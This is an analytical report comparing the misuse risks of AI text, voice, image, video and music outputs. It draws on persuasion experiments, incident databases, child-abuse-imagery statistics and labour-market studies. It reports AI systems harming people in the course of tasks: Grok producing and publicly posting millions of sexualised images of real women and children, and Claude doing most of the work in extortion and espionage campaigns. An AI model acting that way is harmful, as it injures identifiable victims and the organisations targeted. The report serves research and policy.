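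The effects of a persuasive conversation also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

Persuasive text can still do harm. A shift of one point can decide a close election, and a campaign that messages voters openly can raise the subject itself, although it has to get them to reply. Given these findings, a comparison of output types should measure how many people each type reaches as well as how much it persuades them. David Rand, who worked on the video study, suggested that video might catch people's attention as they scroll even if it is no better at changing their minds. If so, video would reach more people, and experiments that show the material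 to every participant would miss that advantage.

### From opinions to money and personal details

A fraudster needs the victim to hand over money, a password or personal details, often within minutes, rather than to change their politics. It therefore hardly matters whether the effect would last a month. Two experiments with honest requests give some idea of how well a chatbot can get people to act.

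*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults had typed conversations with chatbots, lasting about seven minutes on average. Some chatbots tried to get people to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while others discussed something neutral. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

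Victims of phishing (the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other personal details) also follow a link and fill in a form. The resemblance is limited because these petitions were genuine, the details were not especially sensitive, and participants had good reason to trust a website that a paid study had sent them to.

A more useful result for judging fraud is that changing attitudes and prompting action turned out to be different skills. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style in the first study, the effect on support for a petition had practically no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing it. In the second study, the fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan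 exactly what they would do, raised it by 23.7 points.

Eight strategies and 15 combinations are a small sample for estimating a correlation, but the result gives reason to doubt any safety test that measures only opinions. OpenAI's low risk rating for GPT-4o's voice is based on which party people said they preferred. A model could have little effect on those preferences and still be good at getting someone to transfer money.

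The expert-persuader team directly tested a request for money by having people decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after a typed conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type everything during the conversation, while the AI could write instantly.

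Both experiments show that typed conversation alone can get people to hand over money and contact details, so a policy that is cautious only about synthetic voices would leave an effective tool unrestricted. Their figures are not success rates for fraud, because neither experiment involved deception and giving away part of a pound one has just received is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

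### Attachment to text and voice

OpenAI was also concerned that people would become attached to GPT-4o. In the model's 2024 system card, OpenAI suggested that a humanlike voice might lead people to trust the model too much or need human company less. Some early testers had spoken to the model as though they shared a bond, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases harmless but planned further study.

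*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes the research that followed, which focused on ChatGPT's voice mode. The research combined an automated analysis of more than 4 million conversations, a survey of more than 4,000 users and a 28-day randomised trial. Randomisation matters because people who choose to talk to a chatbot may already differ from those who prefer to type.

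*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

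The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. What did predict them was how much people used the chatbot. Those who chose to use it more had consistently worse outcomes, whether they typed or talked. (In a version of the paper from March 2025, Fang and colleagues had described the effects of text and voice differently, so older accounts of the trial may not match this result.)

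The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but let participants choose how much to use it, so the results don't establish that long hours made people lonely. Lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often, heavy use may have kept people from their friends, or both. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and were more drawn to it also tended to be more dependent on it, but the direction of causation is again unclear.

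The result for voice is firmer because it comes from random assignment. But with about 327 people for each of the three formats, the trial could have missed a small effect, and four weeks is a short time to form an attachment. Someone who picks a favourite voice and uses it for years might also respond differently from a volunteer who was assigned one.

Experiments suggest that people can start to prefer AI for emotional support without hearing a voice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute typed conversation with a person or an AI. Only participants who had wanted the AI rated its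 support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had originally wanted.

Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the same trial that Fang reported. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This is compatible with Fang's finding, since someone can prefer to confide in a chatbot without being any lonelier or more dependent. These studies give developers worried about attachment more reason to watch how long people use a product and what they confide in it than to treat voice as the main danger.

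### Personalisation and familiar speakers

Tailoring arguments to each reader, another possible reason for caution about text, made language models only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about each person's views and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 of a percentage point on average and never more than one point, whereas holding a conversation added roughly three. Familiarity with the chatbot didn't clearly increase persuasion either. In the eight-week field experiment, people who already trusted the assistant moved slightly more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

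These experiments barely test the effect of trust in a particular person. The human persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers caution that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts. They note that relationships can make text messages unusually effective.

Voice cloning exploits this kind of trust. OpenAI's low rating for GPT-4o came from an experiment on political persuasion, so it isn't evidence about calls in which the model sounds like the listener's daughter. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners usually mistook a clone for the real speaker, but their study didn't include requests for money.

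On present evidence, output type by itself has a small effect on persuasion and no detectable effect on attachment over four weeks. Conversation and the amount of information a model supplies affect people's beliefs more, and time spent with a chatbot is more closely linked to dependence. The case for extra caution about voice depends mainly on whose voice it is. Scammers can also impersonate people in text, for example by taking over a relative's messaging account. To separate the effect of speech from the effect of a familiar identity, researchers could arrange for volunteers to receive the same small request in a typed message from a relative's account, in a call using that relative's cloned voice, and in a call using a stranger's voice, with the caller claiming to act for the relative. Comparing responses to the two calls would show how much the familiar voice adds. Comparing responses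 to the message and the cloned-voice call would show how much speech adds when people believe they know who is asking.

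## What recorded cases of misuse show

Experiments can show how a cloned voice or a chatbot affects volunteers, but researchers rely on news stories, complaints to the police and reports from technology companies to find out how people use these tools outside a study. How cases get into these records strongly affects which type of output looks most dangerous.

### How cases enter the datasets

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, counted cases by output type. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, looked for media reports of misuse published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, then searched by hand using keywords. After removing duplicates and irrelevant stories, they had 191 cases. A case could involve several tactics, so the counts below add up to more than 191.

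| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Inventing people, such as fake account holders | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Producing or spreading material in bulk | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Fabricating evidence | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Sexual imagery of adults without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other uses of a person's likeness | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
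| Copying work or brands; targeting individuals | 2 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 |

Images have the highest total, but the output type that looks worst depends on the harm, as it did in Loth's survey of experts. Audio and video account for 49 of the 56 impersonations, images and video for 31 of the 34 counts of sexual material, and text for more than half of the bulk production.

The search terms may have affected the totals too. Marchal's keywords included text, image and video products such as GPT, Midjourney and Sora, but no voice-cloning or music product, though general terms such as "deepfake" would still have caught many voice cases. The researchers also acknowledge that misuse involving fake people may attract more press coverage than other misuse.

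Public databases are larger but no easier to compare. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, so the OECD's larger total does not show that it found six times as much harm.

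The OECD also has two entries dated 23 January 2026 for a single episode, in which people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures: *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). Anyone counting entries would count this episode twice, and would give roughly three million images the same weight as two fake audio clips.

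Researchers can look for cases that newspapers miss, but the total depends on whom they ask. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) began with a keyword search of four databases, including complaints to two US government agencies. The search produced 734 possible voice incidents for the researchers to check by hand. They then invited people to submit incidents they had "experienced and suspected", and contacted celebrities and an association of voice actors. This is a sensible way to learn what happens to voice actors, but it can't show how common their problems are compared with anyone else's.

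Public reporting also favours sudden events that make a clear news story or legal case, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Such reporting is therefore more likely to miss a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The records are strongest for sexual imagery of children, because trained analysts examine the files. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

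The widely quoted 26,000% rise in videos is correct but poorly reflects the overall trend. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase for images and videos together at 14%. That implies a 2024 total of about 7,040, nearly all still images, with the number of still images falling to about 4,590 in 2025. Offenders seem to have moved from pictures to video as video models improved. A developer looking only at the 2024 figures would have concluded that video was hardly a problem.

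The AI videos were also more extreme. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) states that 65% of them were in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images the charity assessed.

AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports with realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so roughly one in 640 involved AI. The true share may be higher, because analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only when they already know the victim from real photographs.

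American figures are far larger and harder to interpret. US companies must report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning the data it used to train AI models. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* how these reports misled the public. The reporting form had one box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for different reasons. In the first half of 2025, Amazon ticked it about 380,000 times for possible matches with known images of real victims. None of those reports concerned AI-generated material, and Amazon later said its scanning method produced many false positives. Newspapers and a US Senate press release had meanwhile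 described a flood of AI-generated abuse imagery.

NCMEC later published a breakdown of the rest in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026):

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 (more than) |
|---|---|
| Users altering existing abuse files with AI tools, without written prompts | 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to know how | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and prompts | 30,000 |
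| Abuse material found in training data (excluding Amazon's reports) | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

Depending on the definition, the American figure for 2025 is therefore 1.5 million, 182,000 (everyone who made, altered, possessed or tried to make such material) or 7,000. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated material were very low in volume. The full-year breakdown is less reassuring, since 182,000 is well above the total for all AI-related reports in 2024. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse imagery since 2023, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

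Nobody keeps comparable records for adults, but demand appears to be heavy. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites research by the analytics company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of synthetic sexual imagery had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. People first used Stable Diffusion mainly to make pictures of celebrities. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, let users train an image model to reproduce a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs, which put anyone with a social media account at risk.

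Classmates are now among the perpetrators. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* describes a service that lets British children ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports that included pictures the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those pictures may be ordinary photo edits, because the category includes every method of faking.

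### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and children with requests to undress them, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the edited images publicly, often where the person in the photograph could see them.

Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, more than 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. Publicity seems to have contributed a lot to the increase.

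Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The *New York Times* ran 525,000 of them through one AI model that looked for women and another that judged whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made over 11 days, including images of men and children. It counted 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period would be sexualised.

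The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group's definition of "sexualised" covered swimwear and underwear, so some of these pictures may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. The definition also did not consider consent, so the OECD's description of three million "non-consensual" images goes further than the estimate supports. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people.

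Even the lower estimate is far larger than the 43,000 videos that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that earlier in the Grok episode, the detection company Copyleaks estimated only about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it observed. The later estimate is about 190 a minute. Copyleaks' figure came from a more limited view of a single day, 31 December, and anyone relying on it would have badly underestimated what followed.

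X added restrictions in stages:

| Date | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Only paying users could ask Grok's public account for images | Editing on X's website and in its app; the separate Grok app |
| 14 January 2026 | Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for any user | Grok's own app and website |
| 14 January 2026 | No generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing through Grok on X, in places where this is illegal | Places where it is legal; Grok's own app and website |

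The first restriction considerably reduced the number of images, though TechSpot described gaps in it. News organisations reported the second announcement differently. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) presents the limit on editing as regional, but in the statement that DW quotes, only the limit on generating images depends on local law. The UK was one of the places where X blocked generation. Google gave no reason for its regional limit on video editing, but X explicitly tied its limit on generating images to legality, which is unusually direct evidence that legal exposure shaped a safeguard.

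The restrictions worked only partly. Afterwards, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sampled images of children were still online on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit deepfakes still on the Grok platform. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards.

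Malaysia and other countries temporarily banned Grok, and several governments opened investigations. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions an investigation by Ofcom, the British media regulator. The European Commission had not concluded its own investigation by December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that X should have anticipated the problem. EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

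Other companies offered image editing at the time without misuse on this scale. Grok combined weak safeguards with a public account that let users make an image and publish it to the victim's followers in one step.

### Fraud and cloned voices

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. Earlier reports did not count these complaints separately, so it is too soon to talk about a trend.

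| Type of fraud with a reported AI connection | Losses in 2025 | How criminals use AI, according to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | Chat messages; fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | Emails in an executive's style; cloned voices asking for payments |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | Fake profiles and scripts; cloned voices of relatives |
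| Employment scams | $13 million | Fake voices, and possibly deepfakes, in job interviews |

The scam people most often associate with voice cloning is a call from a relative who seems to be in trouble. The FBI calls these "distress" scams, and victims reported losing more than $5 million to them in 2025, about 0.6% of all reported losses involving AI. Investment scams account for 71%, and many of those may rely mainly on text, because a chatbot can keep up thousands of different conversations at once.

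Americans may lose more than $5 million a year to voice cloning. The FBI doesn't divide losses by output type, so cloned voices could also account for some of the investment and business losses. Many victims also don't realise that AI was involved.

A complaint that mentions a cloned voice doesn't prove that one was used. A criminal can imitate a sobbing teenager without any software, and the parent who took the call rarely has a recording to test. In Barrington's study, volunteers misjudged about four in ten clones even when they were listening for them.

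Surveys by companies that sell protection are weaker evidence still. In 2023, the security company McAfee asked about 7,000 adults in seven countries about AI voice scams. Ten percent said it had happened to them, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. Those answers show that people worry about voice cloning, but respondents had no reliable way of knowing whether a caller had used it.

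Better-documented cases tend to involve companies, which keep records of payments and meetings. Marchal and colleagues include one in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of several coworkers. That theft was about five times what victims reported losing to distress scams in all of 2025. Because the call involved both faces and voices, it is hard to say whether a count should list it under video or voice.

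### Elections

Influencing public opinion was the most common goal in Marchal's data, at 27% of reported cases. Many of these cases involved emotive pictures of war or urban decay, some made by party staff for campaign advertisements. Others involved supposedly leaked recordings of politicians.

The best-known case of voice misuse took place in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The US communications regulator fined him $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

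The fake Biden call shows how cheaply one person can imitate a president's voice and reach a large audience. We don't know whether it kept anyone from voting, and Biden won the primary easily. The case is in every dataset partly because many people would recognise the voice and know that the message was wrong. A fake of a town council candidate would be much easier to miss.

Comparisons with cheaper methods also cast doubt on how much AI adds. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half without AI at modest cost. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly cropped or slowed-down videos, appeared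 about seven times as often as AI-generated material.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is persuasive for single pictures and clips, because people who want to believe a story need little help from technology. It applies less well to material that depends on volume, such as comments from thousands of invented people, which would be expensive to produce by hand. All of this evidence predates current voice and video models, so it can't show how much AI affected the US midterm elections of November 2026.

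### Text and code

Cyberattacks account for only three of about 250 goals in Marchal's data. Most press reports of attacks on AI systems described researchers demonstrating weaknesses. Journalists can't easily tell when a criminal has used a chatbot to write code, because the finished code seldom reveals who or what wrote it.

Developers can see much more, because customers' requests pass through their servers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms. In November 2025, it attributed a spying campaign against about 30 organisations to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions, and that the attackers succeeded against a small number of targets.

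OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024 on accounts it has banned. Many belonged to propaganda operations that used its models to write posts and comments, and few of these operations seem to have reached many real people. This broadly fits the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, where the difficulty was getting people to see the arguments at all.

These reports are valuable, but outsiders can't verify most of them. The developer decides which cases to publish and usually leaves out technical details, sometimes for good reasons. It may also want to look vigilant or to emphasise how capable its model is. The reports can't cover downloaded models, so they will always make misuse of closed models look more common than misuse of open ones.

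The attacks that Anthropic described directly harmed specific organisations, and they were carried out with a model that produces text. That makes them more relevant to a release decision than the much larger number of press stories about fake articles and book listings.

### Why the totals can't rank output types

The number of recorded cases depends on at least four things:

recorded cases = uses × share that are abusive × share that someone recognises as AI × share of those that get reported

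Suppose that people use image models ten times as often as voice models, but that each use of a voice model is five times as likely to be abusive. Suppose also that people recognise fake pictures more often than fake calls, and that companies have to report some illegal images but not fraudulent calls. The numbers are invented.

| | Images | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 100 million | 10 million |
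| Share that are abusive | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Abusive uses | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share recognised as AI | 50% | 20% |
| Share of those reported | 80% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 4,000 | 100 |

The database would contain 40 image cases for every voice case, even though there were only twice as many abusive uses of image models and each use of a voice model was five times as risky as each use of an image model. If a new law then raised the reporting rate for voice to 80%, recorded voice cases would rise from 100 to 800 with no increase in crime.

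Something similar has happened with another crime. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the increase directly to the law and regards the new figure as more realistic.

Unusually, researchers knew the total number of images in the Grok episode as well as the number of sexualised ones. But the abusive share, 41% or 65%, is for one account during a craze and should not be applied to image models in general. A proper comparison of output types would require developers to publish how often each type of model is used, how many requests they block and how many harmful ones they later discover.

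### Severe harm and missing records

The evidence of severe harm is strongest for sexual imagery of identifiable people, because the file itself is proof and an analyst can often confirm who is in it. Most of the recorded material consists of still images, but the IWF's figures show how quickly that can change. There is good evidence that serious voice frauds happen, but very little about how many there are. Individual political fakes are easy to document, but it is hard to establish their effect on votes.

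Music barely appears in any of these records. Marchal's data contains three counts of audio used to copy someone's work, and none of the datasets has a category for sound effects. Incident databases are badly suited to recording the harm musicians complain about most, because a songwriter whose income falls by a tenth has no single event to report.

The absence of recorded cases is especially weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a type of model had a 2% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, there would be about a 94% chance of three years passing without one. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be little reason to think the annual risk was zero rather than 2%.

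Records of misuse can also be missing because a developer kept its model private, as Microsoft did with VALL-E 2, or because victims never learn what happened to them. In both cases, a developer would need other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, before taking the lack of records as a sign of safety.

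## Market data on disruption to creative work and information channels

Songwriters can lose income to AI without anyone breaking a rule or misusing the technology. If thousands of café owners generate background music instead of paying for it, musicians earn less. Filters aimed at bad actors can't prevent this, because the café owners are ordinary customers. Evidence of this kind of harm comes mostly from markets and from institutions that handle large volumes of material.

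### Scientific papers

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, tried two remedies in 2026. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly hadn't checked what a language model wrote for them, for example because they cited papers that don't exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity campaigners welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban targets carelessness. It doesn't apply to a scientist who uses AI to write four sound papers instead of two, although volunteers still have to moderate all four.

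In October, arXiv limited submissions from everyone. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. At the earlier rate of growth, the 2026 figure would have been about 25,000. AI may not account for all of the other 15,000 or so, but Boboris says it is helping to drive the increase.

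arXiv's new limit is two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who used Claude to organise the argument, objects that arXiv is setting the pace of published science by how much time its volunteers have rather than by how much science people are doing. This is a real drawback, and it affects careful researchers as well as careless ones. But September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, and arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

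Submissions to a preprint server rose to a record 42,152 in the first month of its cap on submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month is too short to judge its effect. But the cap restrains only people who would have exceeded it, so it will do little if the growth comes from many people each submitting one extra paper.

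### Music uploads and music listening

AI has increased the supply of music much more than it has changed what people listen to. In November 2025, Deezer was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 34% of all uploads. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that the share had passed half for the first time by July 2026. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), from October, puts the number at nearly 90,000 a day, or more than 50% of uploads on peak days.

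These figures imply that Deezer received roughly 90,000 to 100,000 non-AI tracks a day at both the start and the end of that year. The AI tracks seem to have added to human uploads rather than replaced them.

Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Streaming fraudsters upload tracks and have software play them to collect royalties. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) points out that a million songs with one stream each are economically equivalent to one song with a million streams. Spreading streams across many songs was less useful to fraudsters when each song took a person hours to make.

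Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. If AI tracks got 2% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music would be 0.3% of all streams. A service that shared out €100 million in royalties in proportion to genuine streams would then pay about €300,000 for AI tracks, which is a small loss to musicians as a group.

The share might be larger on other services. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, which may be part of the reason few people hear them. The company also sells its detection software, so it has an interest in presenting AI music as a problem. Its figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks, not songs that musicians made with some help from AI.

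Many people also listen to AI-generated music without knowing it. In its November 2026 survey, Deezer found that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while its internal data showed that 57% of people did. One track is enough to put someone in that 57%, so AI music could still be a very small share of listening. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the research company Luminate in which net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025.

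### Musicians' income

*Musicians at Work in the Platform and AI Era* (de Rijk and Prey, 2026) surveyed about 1,200 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. It found that 77% earned less than €10,000 a year from music and 83% were dissatisfied with their streaming royalties. The survey shows that many musicians could not easily absorb a loss of income, but it can't show how AI has affected their incomes because it doesn't compare them before and after AI music generators appeared.

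The large losses that campaigners quote are forecasts. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, commissioned a study that put nearly 25% of music creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. MusicRadar reports that the study also projected that AI music would bring in 20% of streaming platforms' revenue by then. AI music would have to grow roughly sevenfold to twentyfold in about two years to reach 20% from its present share of listening on Deezer. That is possible, but CISAC wants stronger regulation, and the forecast assumes that the rules stay as they are.

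Some of musicians' complaints are about ordinary misuse. TIME's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026) reports that Sony Music had asked for the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs that impersonated its artists. A record company can demand the removal of such songs, but it has no similar complaint against an original AI track that people play instead of a human one.

### Freelance writing, coding and images

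The best measurements of disruption come from freelancing websites. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for work less exposed to AI. Posts for image work fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

Demirci and her co-authors studied more than a million job posts from one large platform, covering July 2021 to July 2023. Demand was falling across the platform, so a drop in writing jobs after ChatGPT's release wouldn't by itself show that ChatGPT caused it. They therefore compared the change in writing, coding and image jobs with the change in data entry, audio and video jobs, which they expected AI to affect less. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed demand for all the jobs equally, such as a weak economy.

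Demirci and colleagues' working paper (2024) gives enough detail to reproduce the result for writing. It measures posts on a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps are equal percentage changes. After ChatGPT's release:

- the average for writing fell by 0.49
- the averages for data entry, audio and video fell by 0.24, 0.07 and 0.07, a mean of 0.13
- the difference is −0.36, and e^(−0.36) is about 0.70

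Writing posts were therefore about 30% lower than if they had followed the comparison jobs. The researchers repeated each estimate with three other statistical methods.

| Type of job | What became available | Main estimate | Range across the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | ChatGPT | −30% | −21% to −32% |
| Software, app and web development | ChatGPT | −21% | −15% to −21% |
| Engineering | ChatGPT | −10% | −8% to −21% |
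| Graphic design | Image generators | −18% | −12% to −18% |
| 3D modelling | Image generators | −16% | −3% to −16% |

The comparison is valid only if the two groups of jobs would have moved together without the releases. They did move together before the releases, and tests using false release dates showed no significant effect. Jobs that people increasingly searched for together with "ChatGPT" also had larger drops.

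The estimates in the table cover different tools over different periods, and some of the ranges overlap, so they don't establish that text models are more disruptive than image models. The method also can't measure the effect on audio and video work, because those jobs are in the comparison group. If AI was already reducing demand for those jobs, the true losses in writing and images were larger than the table shows.

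Researchers disagree about how AI has affected freelance image work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied Upwork, another freelance platform. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), the Upwork study found a significant drop in demand for text and coding work but not for image work. The 2026 paper contrasts this with research in which design, image-editing and art freelancers lost both jobs and pay. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because Liu and her co-authors studied the effect of ChatGPT, which came out months after the main image generators and could not generate images at the time.

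The result for writing has held up better. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% compared with what earlier trends predicted, with the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%. Even in work that AI complements, clients wanted fewer beginners, so the gains went mainly to people with specialised skills.

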